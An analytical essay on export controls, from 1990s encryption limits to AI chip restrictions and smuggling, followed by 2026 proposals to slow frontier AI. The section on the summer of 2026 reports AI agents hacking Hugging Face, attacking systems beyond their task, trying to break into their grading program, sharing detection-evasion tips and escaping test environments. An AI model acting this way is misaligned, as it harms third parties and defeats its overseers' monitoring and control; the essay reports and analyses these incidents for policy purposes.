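Limits on software are fragile, as they are for autonomous weapons, but hardware may be easier to control. The United States limited exports of strong encryption from the Cold War until 2000, and it has limited exports of the chips used to train AI since 2022. An export control is a legal limit on selling or sending a technology abroad, so neither policy stopped Americans from using these technologies at home.

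### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys a spy has to try. A machine that tests a billion keys a second would need 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key, 2.3 years for every 56-bit key and about 10^22 years for every 128-bit key.

For most of the twentieth century, hardly anyone outside governments had strong encryption. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that let two people communicate secretly even if they had never met. When companies began to connect their computers in the 1980s, they wanted encryption. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, did not want its targets to have it.

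Until 1996, American law classed encryption products as munitions. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history from an institute that supports encryption, explains that by 1994 officials usually refused export licences for products with keys longer than 40 bits, though they were more lenient with financial products. Apple, Microsoft and Lotus therefore sold versions with weaker encryption abroad. Many smaller companies could not afford to make two versions, so their American customers got the weaker one too.

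In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let the police listen. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and release the halves when the police had legal authority. Nobody had to buy the chip, but officials planned to order so many that it would become the standard. Two of the 320 public comments they received were favourable. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that users could block the government's access and still have the encryption. The chip was defunct by 1996.

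Officials then offered to let companies export stronger encryption if an approved third party held the keys. American companies resisted, and the European Commission rejected the idea in 1997.

### Code that anyone could copy

By then strong encryption was already abroad. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann had released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that encrypted email and files. People uploaded it only to American sites, but foreign users soon had copies. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years, but this did not remove the copies already abroad. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked whether he could export a cryptography textbook and a disk containing the code printed in it. The State Department allowed the book but restricted the disk, although anyone with the book could type in the code.

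Foreign programmers also wrote their own encryption software. Kehl and colleagues cite a 1999 count of more than 500 foreign companies, in nearly 70 countries, that made or distributed encryption products, which were on average comparable in quality to American ones. A 1998 study by opponents of the controls had projected that the controls would cost the American economy $35–95 billion over five years. The wide range suggests how little anyone knew about the cost, but Congress took the forecast seriously. A bill to lift most of the restrictions eventually had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority.

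The controls were also challenged in court. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 over rules restricting publication of an encryption program he had written. The next year, a district judge held that source code counts as speech. In May 1999, Judge Fletcher wrote for an appeals court that the rules were an unconstitutional "prior restraint on speech" because they required a licence before publication. But the court withdrew this opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein lost in 2003 because the judge found he had no standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. No final ruling struck down the controls, but the risk of one gave officials another reason to relax them.

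The US government relaxed its controls on encryption exports in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's ordinary export list. In 1998 the government stopped requiring licences for 56-bit products. In September 1999 it announced the end of nearly all limits on retail products, whatever the key length, and the new rules followed in January 2000. Some limits remained, including those on sales to sanctioned countries.

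The US government tolerated leaks in its export controls for years while few people wanted encryption. The controls became much harder to defend when banks, shops and software companies around the world needed encryption software, which cost almost nothing to copy. Foreign programmers could supply equivalent code, so refusing an American company a licence mainly shifted the sale to a foreign competitor.

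Kehl and colleagues also credit the relaxation with helping to launch the internet economy. Bernstein disputes that online commerce depended on it, pointing out on the cr.yp.to blog (2024) that internet commerce was already booming by 1999 and that Amazon dates from 1994. The controls had not stopped Americans from shopping securely within the United States, so commerce probably needed the change less than software exporters did.

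The Mechanize essay counts the encryption controls among the bans that collapsed within five years. That timespan fits the final dispute over them, but by 1996 preventing the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products abroad had been a major aim of American policy for at least two decades. Weak versions did spread, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make many phones and websites use the old export-grade keys, which the attackers could then break within hours. The controls therefore probably delayed strong encryption in everyday foreign software, but they left security weaknesses that outlasted them by fifteen years. Nobody knows how long the delay was, because few people wanted encryption before they had networked computers.

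### Why chips are harder to copy

Making an advanced chip requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Nvidia designs AI chips but does not manufacture them. TSMC prints the designs onto discs of silicon, one layer at a time, using machines from ASML and from American and Japanese companies. It then joins the finished chips to fast memory from other suppliers, a step called packaging. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that suppliers have struggled to meet demand for manufacturing, packaging and memory.

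ASML's most advanced machines print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the previous generation. A laser produces this light by striking tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. Lenses would absorb the light, so extremely smooth mirrors guide it to the silicon. A rival who stole the complete plans would still need the specialised suppliers and years of practice.

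A factory without these machines can print similar features with older ones by exposing each layer several times, but every exposure takes time and can go wrong. If a chip needs 20 exposures and each one succeeds 99% of the time, about 82% of the chips will work. If the older machines need 60 exposures, about 55% will work, a third fewer.

The United States also claims authority over some products that foreign companies make with American technology. TSMC depends on American machines and software, so it may need an American licence to sell a chip made in Taiwan to a customer in China. The United States had no similar leverage over foreign programmers, who could write equivalent encryption code with a textbook and an ordinary computer.

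### The rules since 2022

The Netherlands has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, in coordination with the United States. In October 2022 the Biden administration went much further, requiring licences to export advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them to China. In 2023 Japan restricted exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands extended its controls to the more advanced of ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines. Both allies made a real concession, because China was a large customer for their manufacturers.

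The 2022 rule restricted only chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Gregory Allen, a researcher at CSIS, told Congress that these sales were legal for a year and that Nvidia's total sales to China in that year exceeded $9 billion. The Commerce Department extended the restrictions to these chips in October 2023. Nvidia responded with the H20, which calculates much more slowly but has fast memory, making it useful for running finished models.

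| Nvidia chip | Could companies in China buy it legally? |
|---|---|
| A800, H800 | Yes, until October 2023 |
| H100 | Never |
| H20 | Yes from 2024; blocked in April 2025; allowed again in July 2025, after which China restricted imports |
| H200 | With a licence, after a change of policy in December 2025; none had arrived by April 2026 |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | No, but some foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could until 2026 |

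In January 2025, at the end of Biden's term, the Commerce Department issued a worldwide licensing rule for AI chips that sorted countries into tiers and also covered the weights of some AI models. Companies and allied governments objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

The government stopped enforcing the worldwide rule and did not replace it for well over a year, which seems to have opened a gap by accident. The rule had absorbed an older restriction on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Feith (2026), a former official in both Trump administrations who wants stronger controls, told senators in *AI and the American Dream* that once enforcement stopped, a company in China still could not buy Blackwell chips, but its subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore apparently could. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department stated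 that such sales need a licence.

A Chinese company could also rent chips in another country's data centre without importing anything. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), issued a rule in November to prevent this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide Chinese companies with computing power of more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That is enough for research and small models, but OpenAI used around 25,000 older chips to train GPT-4.

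The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also formally cancels most of the worldwide licensing rule, including its controls on model weights, which the government had stopped enforcing long before.

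As of early December 2026, Blackwell chips remain off limits to Chinese companies, officials consider H200 sales case by case, and renting chips on a large scale requires a licence. The renting rule is too new to judge.

### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China AI chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total AI compute, which implies that the total was equivalent to about 2 million H100s, or roughly 9% of the world's AI compute.

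Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up the chips that had allegedly left legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. It then estimated sales inside China from the number of dealers and the size of their orders, which gave 700,000. The two figures roughly agree, as they should, since every smuggled chip needs both a source and a buyer.

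The greatest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that detected cases make up between 10% and 80% of the total. Two cases account for most of the known volume. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged people connected with the server maker Super Micro, alleging a $2.5 billion scheme to divert servers. The prosecutors state explicitly that $510 million worth reached China. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's checks accounted for about 86,000. Nobody has shown where the rest went, and Epoch AI's estimate allows that none went to China.

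Trade records provide separate evidence on chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The mismatch is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons.

Smuggling on this scale weakens the controls without making them useless. Buyers of smuggled chips may pay 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so even leaky controls can act like a tax of 50–100%. These buyers also go without the seller's normal support. One leaked copy of PGP could supply everyone in the world for free, but every smuggled chip has to be delivered, and smugglers take the same risk again with each order.

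### Chinese chips and the shortage

Chinese production has not filled the gap. Feith cites estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or 1–2% of the 6.89 million expected from American companies. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei in 2025 was higher, at roughly 6% of the world's AI chips, so estimates depend heavily on the method and the year. As of June 2026, Huawei's newest chip still performed worse than Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022.

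Epoch AI points to two obstacles. Equipment controls make it expensive for Chinese manufacturers to mass-produce chips, and the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. No export control directly caused the software problems, so the controls do not account for the whole gap.

Leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described their limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint, according to Feith. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2026 that China has more than enough chips for its national security and that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence", as quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. Both claims may be self-interested, since Huang wants permission to sell to China and the Chinese executives may be hoping for subsidies. Still, companies pay smugglers' prices for chips,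 which suggests they have fewer than they want.

China nevertheless restricted imports of the H20 and had received no H200s by April 2026. Feith suggests that some officials want to force Chinese laboratories to buy from Huawei, while others may be waiting for Blackwell chips or relying on smuggled and rented ones. The Chinese government apparently accepts a shortage now in return for a chip industry that foreigners cannot cut off. Using a bottleneck against a country gives it a reason to build a substitute. Feith replies that China's drive for self-reliance began long before the chip controls, and that it came to dominate solar panels and electric cars without any comparable restriction.

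### Why a short lag does not settle the question

Despite the shortage, Chinese models are close behind American ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI found a longer gap in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

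A large disadvantage in compute can produce a short lag, so these figures do not prove that the controls failed. Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains its models with a tenth of the compute of its American rivals. If it keeps up with the fivefold yearly growth in training compute and the 3- to 60-fold yearly gain from better methods, its effective compute grows by a factor of 15 to 300 a year. It would then reach its rivals' current level in five to ten months.

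By the same arithmetic, a three-month lag corresponds to a twofold to fourfold disadvantage. Chinese laboratories may have kept the lag this short by using their chips more efficiently or by concentrating them on a few models. They also learn from American models through distillation, collecting a model's answers in bulk and training another model to imitate them. Feith wants the government to act against distillation, which chip controls do not prevent.

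A comparison of the best models also leaves out how many copies each country can run. If two countries have equally capable AI agents but one has ten times as many chips, that country can run about ten times as many of them. For economic output or scientific research, this could matter more than a few months' difference in ability. The measured lag also excludes models that companies have built but not released, so the real gap could be longer or shorter.

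Nobody can observe what Chinese laboratories would have built with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips. They might have caught up or taken the lead, or they might have been only slightly better than they are now. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that if the United States blocked all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and none were smuggled, the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China. Approving just one chip, a reduced version of Blackwell called the B30A, would sharply shrink that advantage. The controls therefore probably have a large effect on how much computing power China obtains, whether or not they affect how far its laboratories lag.

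But a restriction offers little protection against the spread of a dangerous ability if it gives defenders only three to seven months before anyone can download a comparable model. Once Moonshot published its weights, anyone could copy them as easily as PGP.

### What Nvidia's lobbying achieved

The chip controls brought the US government into conflict with Nvidia, one of the world's most valuable companies. On 3 December 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met members of the Senate Banking Committee and pressed them to drop a provision that would have made sales to China harder, according to The National (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that he also met President Trump that day. Later that month Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds.

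The government would collect $2.5 billion on $10 billion of sales. The payment would not reduce the danger of selling a chip to a rival, but it would give the government a financial reason to approve more sales. This is a very direct example of economic interest weakening a security restriction.

Nvidia's lobbying may not have caused the change. Trump had discussed chip purchases with Xi Jinping at their October summit, so the sales may have been part of a wider trade bargain. China's government also had influence. Feith says the administration shelved a rule covering subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies after Beijing threatened to retaliate. Export controls can therefore face pressure from both the seller at home and the buyer abroad.

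Nvidia kept trying to influence Congress in 2026. In March two senators asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether Huang's remarks about smuggling had misled the officials who granted Nvidia's licences (Reuters, *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators*, 2026). In June he had a private dinner with Republican senators after declining to testify at a public hearing. Warren (2026), a prominent critic of Nvidia and one of the two senators who made the March request, asked whether he had been lobbying to block bills on chip exports, but did not show that he had.

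By the end of November the politics had changed. Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies to verify who was using its chips and where, and would support efforts in Congress to limit chip transfers, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). It had good reason to cooperate, because a personal scandal that led Huang to resign briefly had drawn more attention to its dealings with China. Huang testified in public on 3 December.

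Nvidia won concessions but did not get the Chinese market back. While demand exceeds supply, it can sell the chips barred from China to customers elsewhere, so it loses some pricing power and future business but few current sales. It could not redirect sales this way under a rule that limited purchases by all customers. The controls have lasted despite strong lobbying, but so far only while the chip industry has had no spare capacity.

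### Controls meant to win a race

American officials never intended these controls to slow AI in general. Feith told senators that the United States must win the AI race with China and that better controls would preserve its lead. American AI companies can still buy as many chips as they can afford, and they face weaker competition from China. To slow these companies, the US government would have to impose costs on them, whereas its present policy helps them.

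This makes the controls good evidence that a few governments can deny a rival much of a valuable technology when they control its bottlenecks, but poor evidence that rivals would limit themselves. A treaty might rely on some of the same methods, such as tracking chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses compute without something like requiring providers to identify their customers. The controls could make an agreement harder to reach, since Chinese officials might see any proposed limit on compute as another attempt to keep China behind.

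## The attempt to slow frontier AI in 2026

The United States designed its chip controls to keep its lead over China. In September 2026, the heads of four leading AI companies said AI development should slow down, and some of them asked governments to help. By early December, companies and governments had made pledges, but no American law limited how fast anyone could develop AI.

### From the 2023 letter to the summer of 2026

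In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk. No major company paused. Google was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, during those months, and in July Musk launched his own AI company, xAI.

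*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the letter came too early because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people much, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling powerful AI. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". This view suits Amodei's company, which did not pause in 2023, but it is reasonable for laboratory research. It is weaker for governments, which could have spent the years since developing inspection methods and laws without waiting for better models.

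Amodei had once called even a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. One of two developments that changed his mind was that AI had begun to contribute heavily to building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He thinks this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026.

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that on 4 June Anthropic warned that AI might design and train its own successors within two years, and called on the major laboratories to slow down or pause temporarily. It adds that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its share offering a few days earlier. Some American researchers were also sceptical. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, called recursive self-improvement a "hype train", according to Scientific American.

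The other development was an incident OpenAI disclosed in July. A large group of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Amodei writes that the agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded their work. The economic damage was minimal, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

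Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes an earlier episode in which OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki and used it to share tips for avoiding detection. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models escaped their test environments.

More than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development, according to Fist and Khan. The week Amodei's essay came out, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%.

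### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make each model safe, and having outsiders confirm that they have done so, without halting training. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

The first is to put outside evaluators inside every frontier company. A team from an organisation such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have roughly the same access as an employee. It would examine how the company trains its models, check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks similarly. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step at once, and Nolan reports that the evaluators may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.

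Evaluators would give rival companies some of the assurance that inspectors give rival states. They might also be easier to accept than inspectors, because they work for neither side and see information that the company already shows its own staff. But they can verify only the companies that let them in, and nobody has proposed sending them to secret military laboratories.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast they advance. They would need their governments' help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, mainly China's.

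According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei ranks the possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require governments to test models for dangerous abilities before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

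He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. The comparison is imperfect because the value of better AI may not level off as the value of extra missiles does. He replies that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, but this is true only if both countries slow down together.

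Amodei argues that without China's participation, pacing can last only as long as American companies' lead over Chinese ones, because after that the Chinese projects would pull ahead. On the public measures described earlier, Chinese models with downloadable weights are three to seven months behind the best American ones. He also writes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. On those figures, the lead is too short for the democracies to gain that much time within his limit.

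The lead might last somewhat longer than this suggests. Chinese laboratories learn partly by imitating American models, so they would have less to copy if American progress slowed. Amodei also wants to keep the chip controls, which could lengthen the lead. But any part of the lead that companies use up in a 2027 slowdown will not be available in 2028, when the models may be more dangerous.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) draws a different conclusion from the same short lead. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. The group thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, so it considers an agreement with China close to essential. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate.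 If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

Amodei rejects a pause of that kind. In November he called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and in December he said he would support a pause only as a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). The two positions differ mainly over who should move first. Pausing first might persuade China's government that an offer is genuine, but it would give up some of the lead before anyone knew whether it had persuaded them.

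### The companies agree and Sacks challenges them

Other AI leaders quickly supported Amodei's essay. It appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington, and Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). At 12.30 p.m. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need "to pace the frontier". He also promised to admit outside evaluators. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

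Agreeing with an essay requires almost no sacrifice, and the four men had not settled what "slow" meant. Berkowitz also suggests that the companies may have wanted to avoid a crackdown whose terms they had not chosen, since the midterm elections were 51 days away and some legislators were demanding action. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that two days earlier Jensen Huang of Nvidia had opposed slowing down.

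David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and was the White House's chief AI adviser until March, challenged the companies that night to slow down on their own, without a new law. He wrote that if they refused, their appeal would prove to be "just another bid for regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for instance by making compliance too expensive for smaller competitors.

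Sacks also accused the companies of seeking an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and opposed any system of official approval for models (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He preferred product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause. Constantin notes that the European Union's rules from 9 December 2026 apply strict liability to software, so a maker can owe damages even if it was careful.

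Sacks has a point that a company does not need permission to stop if it sincerely believes it is endangering everyone. But he ignores what a company loses by slowing down alone. He told the companies to "agree not to build" superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Antitrust law might forbid such an agreement between competitors. Altman nevertheless said OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for an exemption.

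The threat of liability also gives companies too little reason to prevent a catastrophe that would kill millions of people, because no company could pay the damages.

Two parts of Amodei's later proposals count somewhat against the charge of regulatory capture. According to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wanted any federal law to let states set stricter rules in most areas and to keep companies liable even if they obeyed it. A company seeking shelter from regulation would be unlikely to ask for either. But a company worth $1.5 trillion could still afford the proposed tests and audits more easily than a new competitor could.

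### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Less than two weeks after the essay, Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

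The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the smaller steps. A channel for reporting incidents could be useful if, for example, American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked Chinese computers, because a prompt warning might stop Chinese officials from mistaking an accident for an act of war. The channel would not slow either country's model development.

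The channel's design was still unclear in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither country had publicly said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Scott Bessent said only that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models.

Neither government appears to have published any result of the November dialogue. When Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen, the specific promise Bessent reported was about military decisions. The Cold War gives some idea of how long it might take to agree on limits. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first limits on long-range missiles nine years later. AI companies expect their technology to change far more in nine years than missile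 designers expected theirs to.

### The White House accord

Trump did not want to slow AI. Two days after Amodei's essay, Basu (2026) described the president's approach in *Washington's AI paralysis* as "all gas, no brakes" and considered a consensus on federal regulation that year almost unimaginable. Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

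On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are supposed to set up four layers of control:

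1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them

The third layer resembles Amodei's first step, but the accord contains nothing like his second. A company could follow all four commitments and still develop AI as fast as it liked, as long as it kept checking what it had built. The outside auditor could matter for pacing later, because any future limit would need someone able to verify it.

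The accord creates no legal requirements, though its text mentions that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The vice president presented it as a sign that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

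The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. OpenAI announced products that let AI work more independently the same day. Internal controls help only if executives act on the warnings, and during Altman's speech The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

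### Three bills and a proposed ban

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stricter state laws in place.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
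|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican supporter) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some unintended actions of their models, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

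The SAFE AI Act comes closest to pacing by law. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after signing, so even if Trump signed it in January 2027, they would apply only from the middle of 2028. That is after the period covered by Amodei's warning about a takeover of the internet, which ended in September 2027. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but to enact the bill they would still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

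Senator Bernie Sanders made a proposal in early September that goes much further. Berkowitz describes it as an attempt to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. This would be suppression in the full sense. It would bind most frontier companies, because they are American, but not Chinese companies. By Amodei's reasoning, the United States would lose its lead within months unless China accepted a similar ban.

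The ban's practical advantage over pacing is that officials can tell whether a company has stopped large training runs more easily than they can judge whether it has taken "adequate time" over safety. They would still have to define which AI systems count as the most advanced, and a fixed limit on computing power would become less effective as improved methods allowed companies to build equally capable systems with less of it.

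### A reported withdrawal in June

The US government may already have forced a frontier model off the market. Parekh writes that in June 2026 it removed Anthropic's best models for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. He doesn't name the models or the legal power officials used. According to The Decoder, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that month, so that was probably one of the models removed.

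A passing remark in a newsletter is weak evidence for such a dramatic event, and the legal details are missing. If officials used an existing power over exports or national security, they could perhaps use it again against a company that objected. If they made an informal request and Anthropic agreed, the case would be little evidence of what the government could impose. Either way, the restriction applied to selling finished models, not to training new ones, and twenty days is a very short delay.

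### What Anthropic did on its own

Anthropic took the clearest voluntary steps. After bringing in outside evaluators, it announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Smaller-scale research would continue. Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

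The same essay set out five elements for a future law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. Under pacing, the government could block a model that reached a given level of ability if its safety and security had not kept up.

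Anthropic adopted a waiting period of only 14 days as an experiment, between a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. The difference roughly indicates how much restraint the company is willing to risk while its competitors are free to continue. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly inadequate. He compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

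Unlike the statements of 12 September, these measures are actions, but Anthropic can end them at any time and no competitor has to match them.

### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

Lifland estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research accelerates as AI does more of the work. The group used the model to project when AI would reach certain levels of ability and how much a given policy would delay them. The inputs are very uncertain, so the possible delays range widely around the median.

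The delay is short because Anthropic is postponing one training run and continuing its other research. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the new model would let a company do research 6% faster than its present model does. If the new model arrives 42 days late, the company spends those 42 days on work it could have finished in 39.6 days with the new model, so it loses 2.4 days. The loss would be larger if the new model were much better than the old one.

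A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model. The table's first two columns of estimates come from Lifland, and the last comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. All the estimates assume that companies keep to the waiting period throughout the years in which AI takes over its own development.

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
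|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

A 60-day wait can cause a delay of more than 60 days because the company has to wait again with each generation, and slower research also makes the next model arrive later. Six 60-day waits would add up to 360 days if all research stopped each time, but Gould and Bostock get only 126 days because researchers continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hopes for.

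Both sets of estimates rely on the same model, so their agreement does not confirm it. Lifland's group thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. The group favours stronger measures than Anthropic's, which may influence how it presents the result. The model could be badly wrong if it understates how much progress depends on very large training runs. Even then, a six-week delay to one run would probably set Anthropic back by about six weeks at most, and the industry by less, since other companies did not stop.

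The group prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap would slow the experiments, whereas a waiting period only takes away the newest tool for a while. Companies would surely resist a cap more for the same reason.

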